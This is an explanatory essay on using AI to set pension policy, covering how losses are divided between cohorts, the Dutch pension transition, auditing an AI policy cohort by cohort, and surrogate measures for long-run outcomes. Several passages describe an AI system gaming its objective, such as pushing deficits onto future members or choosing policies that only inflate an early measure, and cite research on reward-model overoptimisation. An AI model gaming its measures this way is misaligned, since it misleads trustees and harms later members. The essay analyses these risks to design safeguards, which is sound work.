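Suppose a collective fund holds £100 million and owes £40 million to pensioners and £60 million to workers. Its assets then fall by 20%, to £80 million. People who have not yet joined will pay in £60 million over their careers. All figures are present values. The trustees could divide the £20 million loss in at least four ways.

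| Rule | Pensioners get | Workers get | Future entrants get | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect pensioners | £40m | £40m | £60m | 33% |
| Cut everyone's benefits equally | £32m | £48m | £60m | 20% |
| Defer the deficit | £40m | £60m | £40m | 33% |
| Spread the loss over all three groups | £35m | £52.5m | £52.5m | 12.5% |

A model scored on this year's complaints will defer the deficit to future members, because people who haven't joined yet won't complain. Pensioners would notice a cut in their next payment, and workers might notice one in their annual statement. If the law forbids deferral, protecting pensioners at workers' expense will probably score best, because most workers won't feel the difference for decades.

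Scoring on the average member gives different results depending on how the average is taken. Every rule costs £20 million in total, so an average in pounds over all three groups gives the model no reason to prefer any of them. An average over present members favours deferral again. If the law rules out deferral and the score is the average percentage cut, the result depends on the share of members who are pensioners. ABP, the Dutch civil servants' fund, has 3.2 million members, according to NL Times' *Dutch fund ABP wins approval to switch to new pension system* (2026). About 1.09 million of them are pensioners, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch pensions could rise by up to 25% for 2 million retirees* (2026). With that mix, protecting pensioners means an average cut of 22%, so the equal cut of 20% scores slightly better. Protecting pensioners scores better once they make up more than 40%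 of members.

Of the first three rules, the equal cut ranks highest under a score based on the worst-off cohort, and spreading the loss ranks higher still if it is allowed. This assumes that "worst-off" means the cohort with the largest percentage cut. If it means the cohort with the lowest income, and pensioners are poorer than workers, the model may protect pensioners instead. The trustees should settle the definition before training, since both look reasonable in a specification.

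### Why cohorts gain from sharing risk and later want to leave

People could agree in advance to share losses they had no part in, even though spreading losses this way may look unfair. Suppose that luck alone decides whether a cohort retires with £300,000 or £200,000 each, with equal probability. If the value of an extra pound falls as in the Ramsey formula with η at 1, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed £245,000. Suppose that two cohorts of equal size agree to split their combined total. The average outcome is still £250,000 each, but there is now a 50% chance of getting exactly that, and the gamble is worth about £247,500. Both cohorts therefore gain about £2,500 a head before anyone knows the result. With ten cohorts, the typical deviation from the average shrinks from £50,000 to about £16,000.

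The gain depends on cohorts having different luck. If returns fall permanently, everyone is worse off and there is nobody to share with.

Roger Gordon and Hal Varian argued in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing* (1988) that private markets cannot share risk with future generations, because people cannot sign a contract with someone who hasn't been born. A government can do it for them through taxes, debt and public pensions. Christian Gollier later applied the idea to pension funds. Chen, Kanagawa and Zhang summarise his two designs in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing in a Defined Contribution Pension System* (2021). In the more ambitious one, the fund counts all future generations' contributions as part of its wealth and borrows against them to invest more. The other bans borrowing but relies on outside shareholders to help finance the fund. Chen and colleagues object that real pension funds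 can't borrow against future contributions in this way, and that it is unclear whether the second design would work without the shareholders.

In 1981, Richard Musgrave proposed a rule for pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay today's pensioners directly. The rule fixes the ratio between the average pension and the average worker's pay after contributions. Suppose workers earn £35,000 each and the pension is set at half their pay after contributions. If the number of workers per pensioner falls from three to two, the pension falls from £15,000 to £14,000, and workers' pay after contributions falls from £30,000 to £28,000.

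| Rule | Pension | Worker's pay after contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | £15,000 | £30,000 |
| Keep the pension fixed | £15,000 | £27,500 |
| Keep the contribution fixed | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| Keep Musgrave's ratio fixed | £14,000 | £28,000 |

Under Musgrave's rule, both groups lose 6.7%. The rule is simple enough to write into law and leaves an AI system very little to decide. Its weakness is that whoever chooses the ratio also sets it for every later generation.

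Under all these arrangements, people can gain by leaving or not joining once they know which cohorts have been lucky. In the two-cohort example, if one cohort does well and the other does badly, the lucky cohort owes £50,000 a head and would be better off leaving. People who have not joined yet are in an even stronger position, because they can check the funding ratio first. If joining is voluntary, they will avoid funds in deficit and join funds in surplus, diluting the buffer. Risk sharing therefore usually depends on compulsory membership. British workers can opt out of a workplace pension or change employers, so a model that recovers a deficit from people due to join in 2040 should allow for some of them not joining.

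### A collective scheme tuned for forty cohorts

Chen and colleagues tested whether a collective fund could still improve on individual saving without borrowing or outside shareholders. In their simulated fund, forty cohorts are working at any time. Each pays in the same amount every year for forty years and takes a lump sum at retirement. Every member has an account, which grows at the rate

expected return + θ × ln(assets ÷ total of all accounts).

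If the fund holds exactly what the accounts add up to, the logarithm is zero and accounts grow at the expected return. After a loss they grow more slowly, and θ sets how much more slowly. (Sweden's public pension system uses a similar adjustment.)

Suppose the same 20% fall occurs when θ is 0.054, one of the values the study arrived at. Ignoring money paid in and out, half the gap closes in 13 years. A member who retires one year after the fall loses about 1%, and one who retires after 13 years loses about 11%. Someone who joins the day after the fall still bears part of it, because their first contribution will be worth about 18% less at retirement. If θ is 1, half the gap closes in eight months, and members bear almost the same risk as if they had saved alone.

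An optimiser chose θ and the share of the fund to hold in stocks so as to maximise the sum of every cohort's expected utility from its lump sum, including cohorts that join after the start. For each pair of settings, the researchers simulated 10,000 futures of eighty years. Because this is slow, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surface to the scores found so far and next tries a point where the surface is high or very uncertain. In their example, 100 tries were enough.

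They repeated this for three markets and three levels of risk aversion. The markets differ in their Sharpe ratio, which is the extra return on stocks over a safe asset, divided by the volatility of stocks. Each cell below gives the best share in stocks, then the best θ.

| Sharpe ratio | Low risk aversion (3) | Medium (5) | High (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83%, 1 | 52%, 1 | 27%, 1 |
| 0.22 | 48%, 0.065 | 33%, 0.054 | 12%, 0.024 |
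| 0.11 | 13%, 0.084 | 6%, 0.072 | 5%, 0.00005 |

In the best market, the optimiser always set θ to 1, the highest value allowed, which meant sharing as little risk as possible. In the other two markets, it shared a great deal of risk. In the worst market with high risk aversion, it adjusted accounts so slowly that the scheme amounted to a defined benefit promise.

Chen and colleagues then compared members who spend their whole career in the fund with people who save alone using the best individual strategy, which starts with a large share in stocks and reduces it towards retirement. With high risk aversion, fund members did better than individual savers in the two weaker markets and worse in the strongest. Chen and colleagues describe this as a benefit in volatile markets, but their figures imply that stock volatility was 15%, 25% and 50% in the three markets, and the fund did worse at 15%,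 which is normal for a broad share portfolio. The comparison was harder on the fund than real life would be, because the individual savers could borrow heavily to invest when young, which few real 25-year-olds can do. The result may also differ between countries, since the paper gives historical Sharpe ratios for 1992 to 2021 of 0.28 in the United States and 0.21 in Germany.

This objective counts future members, but gives them less weight the later they retire. It discounts utility by a factor of 0.98 a year, which is a δ of about 2%, four times the British figure. A cohort that retires in year 80 has a fifth of the weight of one that retires now. Anyone who joins after year 40 has no weight, because they retire after the simulation ends. The objective gives the lowest possible score to settings under which the fund runs out of money in any simulated future, but it does not penalise a deficit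 left in year 80.

The study also assumes compulsory membership and, in its main results, cohorts of equal size. When the researchers used projections of Germany's ageing population instead, welfare became uneven across cohorts. They suggest adding fairness to the objective or to the growth formula, but leave this for later work. Developers can't count on fairness emerging by itself, because a sum of welfare over cohorts doesn't measure how evenly it is distributed.

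### A minimum pension and a limit on debt

In *Time-consistent pension policy with minimum guarantee and sustainability constraint*, Hillairet, Kaakaï and Mrad (2022) build the protection into the rules of a model pay-as-you-go system. The system has a buffer fund, which a planner can invest, add to or borrow from. The planner must always keep every pension at or above a guaranteed minimum and the fund's debt within a limit, such as a share of national income.

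Within those constraints, the planner maximises the utility of pensioners over time plus the utility of having money in the buffer. The second part represents future generations. For a standard family of utility functions, and where every pensioner receives the same amount, the best policy is

pension = minimum + k × (F − X).

F is the buffer fund. X is an imaginary fund that receives the same contributions, pays only minimum pensions and stays within the debt limit. The difference F − X is the cushion, the money that the planner can spend without endangering the guarantee. The factor k increases with pensioners' average past contributions and with the weight on current pensioners relative to future generations. If risk aversion is 0.5, which the model allows, doubling that weight quadruples current pensioners' share of the cushion.

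If the cushion runs out, someone must lower the minimum pension, allow more debt or give pensioners less weight. It runs out sooner if there are more pensioners or if they have more weight. The timing does not depend on how much money the fund starts with, because a larger cushion leads to proportionally larger pensions. When the cushion runs out, the weight on the buffer, and so on future generations, also falls to zero. This can happen even if the objective stays consistent over time.

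Hillairet and colleagues avoid a fixed end date because models with one tend to spend the whole fund just before it. This avoids a fault in the eighty-year simulation. But their model represents future people only as a sum of money, so it can't distinguish someone who joins in 2030 from someone who joins in 2055. The guarantee also assumes that an imaginary fund such as X can exist, which is uncertain when no market sells full insurance against a falling birth rate. The paper is theoretical and gives no numerical results, so it is more useful as a template for constraints than as evidence about how well they work.

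### The Dutch transition

The Netherlands is dividing about €1.7 trillion of collective pension savings between generations, the largest real test of these questions. Much of the earlier argument was about the discount rate that funds used to value their promises. Suppose the fund in the example is back at £100 million. At a discount rate of 2%, its promises to pensioners, due in eight years on average, are worth £40 million, and its promises to workers, due in thirty, are worth £60 million. At 3%, the pensioners' promises are worth £37 million and the workers' £45 million.

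Raising the discount rate by one percentage point lifts the funding ratio from 100% to 122%, although the fund's assets have not grown. If the fund shares out the apparent surplus in proportion to what it owes each group, pensioners end up with £45 million of the £100 million and workers with £55 million. The change moves £5 million from workers to pensioners, because the promises to workers fall due later and so shrink more. Dutch pensioners' groups long wanted a higher rate, so that funds could raise pensions in line with prices. Their opponents replied that younger members would pay for it if the higher returns did not materialise.

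The Dutch parliament ended most of the argument over how to divide gains and losses by abolishing the common pension promise. Under a law in force since 1 July 2023, funds have until 1 January 2028 to move to individual accounts whose value follows investment returns. European Pensions' *Two more Dutch pension funds join new pension system* describes the two available contracts. One combines collective investment with a solidarity reserve that can soften market shocks, while the other offers more individual choice but no such reserve. Funds still have to divide the existing money once, and to assume a future return when they turn an account into a yearly income.

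De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank and pension regulator, checks each division. DNB's *Towards the new pension system* requires funds to work out the financial effects and balance members' interests. According to the trade magazine IPE, DNB takes this to mean that all groups should benefit more or less equally, and it told many funds, including the concrete industry's, to move capital from pensioners to younger and active members. Negotiations over these changes were one reason many funds postponed their switch from 2026 to 2027.

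By 30 June 2026, 34 Dutch pension funds with €589 billion had converted to the new rules and €1.131 trillion remained under the old ones, according to DNB figures in European Pensions' *Dutch Wtp pension fund assets reach €589bn as transition progresses*. A government monitor, covered in European Pensions' *96% of Dutch pension members set to transition to Wtp by mid-2027*, found that 51% of members had transferred by then. Another 37 funds, including ABP, plan to switch on 1 January 2027. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *240.000 mensen blijven in oud pensioenstelsel achter* (2026) reports that 29 funds with 240,000 members will not convert existing pensions.

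Pensioners have done well so far. Funds that converted in 2026 raised pensions by an average of 13.6%, mostly by sharing out their buffers, IPE reports. Gore-Langton cites Aon's estimate that pensioners in the ten largest funds switching in January will gain 17% on average. These are one-off gains, and Nieuws.nl's *Grote fondsen* (2026) reports that three large funds that have already converted expect to raise pensions by only about 0.5% to 0.6% in 2027.

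The amount to share out also depends heavily on the date. ABP's funding ratio fell to 119.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IPE, and was 126.6% at the end of May, according to NL Times. That is a surplus of €19 or €27 for every €100 owed. Someone who joins ABP in 2030 will have no claim on whatever it distributes, but will not inherit an old deficit either.

Some people lose in ways that a comparison of age groups would miss. Under the old Dutch system, workers of all ages typically paid the same percentage of salary and earned the same pension for it, although a young worker's money had longer to grow. Young workers therefore subsidised older colleagues and expected to be subsidised later themselves. People who are in their forties and fifties when this system ends have paid the subsidy but will not receive it, so many funds and employers offer compensation. DutchReview's *Tens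 of thousands risk losing Dutch pension compensation* (2026) warns that workers who change jobs in 2026 could miss out on tens of thousands of euros.

### Auditing an AI system's policy cohort by cohort

An auditor can check an AI system's policy for the same kinds of transfer before the trustees approve it. The method compares the policy with the rule it would replace:

1. List every cohort up to an agreed end date, including those that have not joined. Add a line for the employer and one for whatever the fund holds at the end.
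2. Run both policies through the same simulated futures.
3. For each cohort, calculate the present value of its benefits minus its contributions under each policy, using market prices to weight the futures. Subtract the old figure from the new one.
4. Add up the differences. They should come to zero, because changing the rules only moves value around. If every cohort appears to gain, the auditor has left out somebody who pays.
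5. Report how each cohort's risk changes as well as its value.
6. Repeat the calculation with other discount rates and end dates, and for groups within cohorts, such as people who change jobs.

The original fund has £100 million, which will become either £80 million or £120 million. If interest is zero, market prices give these two futures equal weight. The old rule divides gains and losses proportionally between pensioners and workers. After training on complaints, the AI system divides gains the same way but passes losses to future entrants.

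| Change from the old rule | Pensioners | Workers | Future entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| If assets fall by 20% | +£8m | +£12m | −£20m |
| If assets rise by 20% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Value today | +£4m | +£6m | −£10m |

The last row shows a transfer that the trustees might otherwise mistake for risk sharing. If the system also passed gains to future entrants, all three values would be zero, but those entrants would carry the fund's entire risk, so the auditor has to report risk separately. For the policy in the table, the report to trustees should state plainly that people who join after 2026 will together be £10 million worse off and that present members will receive the money.

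## Choosing early measures that stand in for late outcomes

A developer with an approved objective still has no results to train on, because pension scheme members' retirement incomes are decades away. One remedy is to replace the late outcome with an early measure that can be observed within months or a few years. Cancer researchers do this when they judge a drug by whether tumours shrink. A pension scheme might judge a new joining process by how many members are still paying in after three years.

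A policy can improve an early measure without improving the late outcome, or even while making the late outcome worse. A surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from several early measures, reduces this risk and makes the prediction's assumptions easier to see.

### Building a surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build the index from two sets of data. The historical data record people's early measures and their late outcomes, but need not record which policy each person was under. The new experiment records each person's treatment and early measures, but the late outcomes haven't happened yet. The procedure is:

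1. In the historical data, fit a function that predicts the late outcome Y from the early measures S and background facts X, such as age and salary. The function μ(s, x) is the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x.
2. Apply μ to everyone in the new experiment, which gives each person a predicted late outcome.
3. Average the predictions in each arm of the experiment (the people who got the same treatment) and subtract the control arm's average from the treated arm's.

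Suppose a pension scheme tests a new welcome letter. In its past records, each extra £100 of contributions in year three is associated with £4,000 more at retirement, and still being a member in year three is associated with £20,000 more. The letter raises average contributions by £50 and the share of people who are still members by two percentage points. Its estimated effect is 0.5 × £4,000 + 0.02 × £20,000 = £2,400 per person. The weights come from the records, so the scheme doesn't have to judge whether contributions matter more than membership.

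This method works well for decisions about enrolment, contributions and guidance, because each member behaves differently and so adds information. It is much less useful for choosing investments, where the obvious early measure is the return so far and a few years of returns reveal very little.

### What has to be true

The index gives the right answer under three assumptions. Below, W is the treatment a person received and P is the dataset they belong to. S(1) and S(0) are the early measures a person would have with and without the treatment, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the corresponding late outcomes. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among people with the same".

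- Random assignment: W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X, in the experiment. Only chance decides which people with the same background get the treatment.
- No bypass: W ⊥ Y | S, X, in the experiment. Once the early measures and background are known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. The relationship between early measures and late outcomes in the historical data still holds in the new experiment.

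Athey and colleagues prove that the difference in the index then equals the treatment's average effect on the late outcome. They also prove that these two datasets cannot show whether the assumptions hold, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome.

The no-bypass assumption fails easily in pensions. Take two new employees who each pay in 3% of salary in their first year, one because she chose to join and the other because her employer enrolled her automatically. The volunteer is probably keener on saving and will probably pay in more later, so her expected pension is larger even though their early measures are identical. This can happen even if automatic enrolment has no hidden side effect, because keenness, which is unmeasured, affects both early and later saving.

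The assumption also fails if the treatment continues after the early measurement, as Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) explain in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*. They show that the index then captures only the effect of a treatment that stops on the day of measurement. Unlike a training course, a new default contribution may last for a whole career. Suppose a policy adds £300 a year to the worker's contributions until 2066. After two years the worker has an extra £612, which at 4% grows to about £2,700 by retirement. The whole policy adds about £28,500, so an index that counts only the extra savings so far would miss nine-tenths of the effect.

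Tran and colleagues propose estimating how people's circumstances change from one period to the next under the treatment, then repeating those changes into the future. This avoids the no-bypass assumption, but requires the pattern of change to stay the same throughout the forecast, which is a strong assumption over forty years.

Data on any forty-year outcome come from people who started forty years ago, which makes them hard to compare with people starting now. People who retire in 2026 after forty years of saving joined their schemes in 1986, when most British workplace pensions promised a retirement income set by a formula. Their early contributions may be a poor guide to outcomes for someone who joins a defined contribution scheme today.

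### From clinical trials to job training

The no-bypass assumption comes from the statistician Ross Prentice, who proposed it in 1989 as a test of whether an early measure could replace the real outcome in a clinical trial. Other statisticians soon objected that an early measure often captures only part of a treatment's effect. Athey and colleagues responded by combining many measures, because several together are more likely to capture the whole effect. They also added the second dataset and stated the comparability assumption, which earlier work had mostly left implicit.

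Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-run results, fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California, and checked how soon they could have used it to correctly estimate the programme's long-run effect in Riverside.

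| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the nine-year result, while the average effect up to then was nearly twice as large. This is encouraging, but someone in Riverside at the time would not have known that three quarters of data were too few and that six were enough.

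Athey and colleagues also tested the assumptions directly by putting the long-run results back. With six quarters of data, the no-bypass assumption passed and comparability failed, although the resulting error happened to be small. They then dropped each assumption in turn. Without the no-bypass assumption, the true effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so the conclusion that the programme helped depended more on the assumptions than on the data.

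They recommend that researchers build a public library of early measures that have matched long-run results in several places. Pension regulators could start one, since a single scheme will rarely run enough experiments of its own.

### When the early measure improves and the late outcome gets worse

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the early measure but worsens the late outcome, even though the two normally improve together. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. CAST enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, then gave some the drugs and others a placebo. The 1991 final report covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average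 of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which were the early measure, but they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms. The measure did not capture this effect, and no amount of data on irregular beats in untreated patients would have revealed it.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) shows that the paradox can also occur without a side effect. Its example is a streaming service whose users differ in how much free time they have. A change might greatly increase viewing among users who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduce it among those who were likely to. Average viewing would then rise, but so would cancellations.

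A pension scheme could easily do the same. Suppose a strongly worded reminder leads 90 comfortable members to pay in £200 a year more, but leads 10 struggling members to stop paying their £1,200 a year. Average contributions rise by £60 a year. If the trustees mainly want to prevent poverty in old age, the reminder has made things worse.

Bibaut and colleagues propose learning from past experiments instead of ordinary records. In those records, people who pay in more end up with more, partly because they were keener savers to begin with. Randomised experiments can show whether policies that made people pay in more also made them end up with more. However, if each experiment is small, one arm will often contain keener savers by chance, which raises both its early measure and its late outcome, so the original bias returns. Adding more small experiments does not remove it. To avoid this, researchers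 can split each arm at random and take the early measure from one half and the late outcome from the other, because chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

Early measures can also influence which policies people try. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) cites evidence that cancer researchers have favoured drugs they can evaluate on short-run outcomes. An AI system that proposes pension policies and is rewarded on early measures would have a similar incentive. It might keep improving how members join and neglect how they draw their income at 70.

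### Evidence from online platforms

Online companies have tested early measures more than anyone else, because they run thousands of experiments and can wait a few months to see the late outcomes. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix, with 1,098 arms in total. They built an index from the first 14 days of an outcome and compared its results with the measured effect on the outcome's 63-day average.

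The index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was positive, negative or unclear. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly four-fifths of the 63-day results were unclear, so a rule that always answered "unclear" would have been right that often. The first 14 days were also part of the 63-day average. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also deserved launching on the 63-day data, and none turned out to be clearly harmful. The index identified 65% of the changes that deserved launching.

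Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster method is probably worth using, since running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the successes it misses, and shorter tests make it possible to run up to four times as many. A pension scheme can't make up for missed successes by running more tests, because it makes few binding decisions and can't try fifty versions of each.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Their standard problem was to predict, from seven days of data, how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect daily users after six months. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, and that published work exaggerates how often they do because reversals make better stories.

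The reversals they knew of clustered in content quality, pricing, and games that get more money out of players. Facebook, for example, stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded the comparison group's after three months. In most of these cases a company could gain something immediately by giving people a worse product. Pension providers have similar opportunities, such as encouraging members to trade more often or move into more expensive funds.

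Participants also found that the short-run version of an outcome often predicts the later outcome as well as any other measure does, as when this week's user count is used to predict the count in six months. They generally preferred simple measures to elaborate indices, partly because decision-makers stop trusting a number that nobody can explain. They also warned that an index can look far more precise than it is, because the usual margin of error covers chance variation in the data but not the possibility that an assumption is false.

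Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. But long-term experiments are a biased sample, because companies usually stop clearly harmful ones early and so learn little about how bad effects develop. The workshop's conclusions are mostly practitioners' judgments, and the report says that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

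In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora varied how many adverts its listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Goli and colleagues (2025), who published the experiment, also checked whether methods that rely on ordinary records would have produced the same long-term estimates. Several sophisticated methods were often biased, and some estimated effects in the wrong direction.

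The newest methods pool many past experiments. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from data up to day 20 in *Many Hands Make Light Work*. Their method finds past experiments with similar early effects and uses them to predict the late effect, without predicting individual outcomes. It had smaller errors than two simplified versions of the surrogate index. The researchers could not test the standard version, which needs data on individual users.

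Hartog and colleagues also found clear evidence against the standard assumptions at DoorDash, where treatment effects changed differently over time from the outcomes themselves. Their own method needs many finished experiments. Pension schemes that pooled their tests could have enough for five-year outcomes by the mid-2030s, but would not have enough for forty-year outcomes until the 2060s.

"Long run" means something quite different in this research from what it means to a pension scheme:

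| Setting | Early data | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | 20 days | 55 days |
| Netflix | 14 days | 63 days |
| The workshop's standard problem | 7 days | 6 months |
| Pandora | 2 months | 1 year, in a 21-month experiment |
| GAIN job training | 18 months | 9 years |
| The worker who joins in 2026 | 3 years, say | 40 years |

The platforms' results are good evidence that an index can work when the world stays roughly the same between the two dates. Over forty years, tax rules, employers, family circumstances and the pension system will change.

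### How far the gains from automatic enrolment shrink

Automatic enrolment makes employees members of a pension scheme unless they opt out. By early measures, it is probably the most successful pension policy of recent decades, but researchers have followed it long enough to see much of the early gain disappear.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after it with 55,937 hired in the year before. They converted each person's savings into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance, assuming a 5% return.

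An estimate based on first-year contributions, which assumed that people accept automatic increases at the high rate earlier research had suggested, put the average gain in saving at 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues accounted for what people did later, the gain fell by 77%, to 0.6%. For someone who earns £30,000 a year for forty years and gets a 4% return, the first figure would mean an extra £74,000 at retirement and the second an extra £17,000.

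They give four main reasons for the fall:

- People without automatic enrolment catch up. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rising from about 25% in the first month to about 80% by the twentieth.
- Many people reject the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third.
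- Many employees leave before they have a full right to their employer's contributions, and forfeit some of that money.
- People who leave withdraw 42% of their pension balances as cash.

The gain shrank proportionally more for some policies than for others. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* (Center for Retirement Research at Boston College), the gain fell from 3.5% to 0.8% of income where firms introduced both features together. Where firms added automatic increases to existing automatic enrolment, it fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. A model trained on first-year savings would overvalue both policies, and the automatic increases proportionally more. To choose between policies, the model therefore needs an early measure that predicts the relative size of their long-term effects as well as the sign.

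Choi and colleagues followed each group for up to five years, not over a lifetime, and assumed that people would behave the same way in every later job. The figures may also be too pessimistic for Britain, where savers generally cannot withdraw pension money before 55. Choi and colleagues note that British opt-out rates did not rise significantly when the minimum contribution went from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income.

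A pension account also doesn't record what members owe elsewhere. Choi and colleagues summarise two studies, by overlapping teams, of how automatic enrolment affects debt. The first, from 2022, found no statistically significant effect on credit scores, financial distress, or debt other than car loans and mortgages. The second, from 2024, had a much larger sample and found that extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the new pension savings. This was within the first study's margin of error, so that study was probably too small to detect it. People enrolled automatically were also more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to get into financial distress. The effect on their overall finances is therefore mixed, and a measure based only on pension contributions would miss these changes in debt and financial distress.

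### Training a model to raise the measure

In all of this research, people designed a policy and then used early measures to evaluate it. Training a model to raise an early measure is riskier, because training searches for the policies that score best, including those that score well only because the measure is wrong.

Some of the damage comes from luck alone. Suppose that policies' true effects on the final pot have a standard deviation of £10,000 around zero, and that the index adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same size. For any one policy chosen in advance, the error is zero on average. But if a model picks the highest-scoring of 100 policies, the winner will score about £35,000 on average, while its true effect will average about £18,000. If it picks from 10,000, those figures rise to about £54,000 and £27,000. Searching more policies still finds better ones here,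 but the average overstatement grows from about £18,000 to £27,000.

Gaming is worse because it can make the chosen policy nearly worthless. Suppose members who paid in £100 more in their first year usually kept paying £100 more every year, which adds about £9,500 over forty years at a 4% return. The developer builds an index that counts every extra £100 paid in the first year as £9,500, and the model can choose from four policies.

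| Policy | Score | True gain at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer letters, which raise contributions by £100 a year for good | £9,500 | £9,500 |
| A better employer match, which adds £200 a year for good | £19,000 | £19,000 |
| A higher default, which adds £300 a year until members undo it after five years | £28,500 | £6,400 |
| Asking members to pay £1,000 of their second year's contributions in the first year | £95,000 | £180 |

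Trustees who used the index to compare the letters with the employer match would choose correctly. A model trained to maximise the same index would choose the last policy, which does almost nothing except bring a payment forward. If the developer instead averages contributions over the first two years, the last policy scores zero, but the model then chooses the higher default, and detecting that error takes more than five years of data.

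The comparability assumption matters most in training. Athey and colleagues show that a failure of comparability causes little bias if the treatment hardly changes the early measures, but training rewards a model for changing them as much as possible. Their example is an advertiser who learns from informative adverts that clicks predict sales, and then switches to clickbait. A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues a similar example. If people active on day seven tend to be active on day 60, a company can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-seven activity but stops it from predicting day-60 activity.

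Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could always check the "true" score, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model harder against one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, while its true score typically rose at first and then fell.

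Adding measures to the index helps because a policy then has to game all of them. But the developer should also keep some good measures out of training and use them only for checking. If the index improves and the held-out measures don't, the model is probably gaming the index. The developer can also limit how far the model may depart from policies in the historical data, because there is no evidence that the index works beyond those policies. Even with these precautions, the developer still needs a comparison group that stays on the old policy after launch.

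### Candidate measures for a pension scheme

A scheme could begin with three measures that it can already calculate, but a model could game all of them. A higher discount rate raises the funding ratio without adding money to the fund, as in the Dutch dispute. Raising the assumed return from 3% to 4% adds £59,000 to the projected pot of the worker who joins in 2026, with no extra contributions.

| Early measure | What it misses | How a model could game it | Safeguard |
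|---|---|---|---|
| Funding ratio | Which cohort bears a loss, and what later entrants will inherit | Use a higher discount rate, or cut benefit increases | Trustees fix the discount rate and see results for each cohort |
| Contribution persistence (the share of members still paying in after five years) | How much they pay, what they borrow, and how their investments perform | Make leaving difficult, or set contributions so low that nobody bothers to leave | Record the amounts paid, complaints, and what happens to leavers |
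| Projected income | Errors in the assumed returns, inflation and length of career | Choose optimistic assumptions, or take more risk to raise the average projection | Someone outside the development team sets the assumptions, and the model reports bad cases as well as the average |

For decisions about enrolment and contributions, the best starting point is probably the amount members still pay in after five years, less any increase in their unsecured debt. The scheme would need members' consent to use credit records, but could ask a random sample instead of everyone. For investment decisions, none of the three measures is good enough to train on by itself. The funding ratio mostly follows recent markets, contribution persistence has little to do with the portfolio, and projected income depends on the return forecast that the trustees need to check.

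## Training on judgments of a decision instead of its results

None of a pension scheme's early measures is good enough to train an investment model on. A developer can instead train the model on an evaluator's judgments of its decisions, which is called process-based feedback, so that training can start in 2026 rather than 2066. But the model then learns what the evaluator thinks a good decision looks like, and nothing in the training corrects the evaluator's mistakes.

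### What each kind of feedback requires of the overseer

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, illustrates the difference with a model that writes software. With process-based feedback, the overseer reads the code, asks the model to explain its choices and judges the work without running the code. With outcome-based feedback, the overseer runs the code, monitors how much computing power it uses and sees what users say in the first hour.

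| | Outcome-based feedback | Process-based feedback |
|---|---|---|
| When the overseer can score a pension decision | Around 2066 | The same week |
| What the overseer has to understand | How to measure the result | The decision, the reasons for it and its likely effects |
| What can mislead the overseer | Luck, other causes, or a model that tampers with the measurement | Reasoning that sounds good and is wrong |

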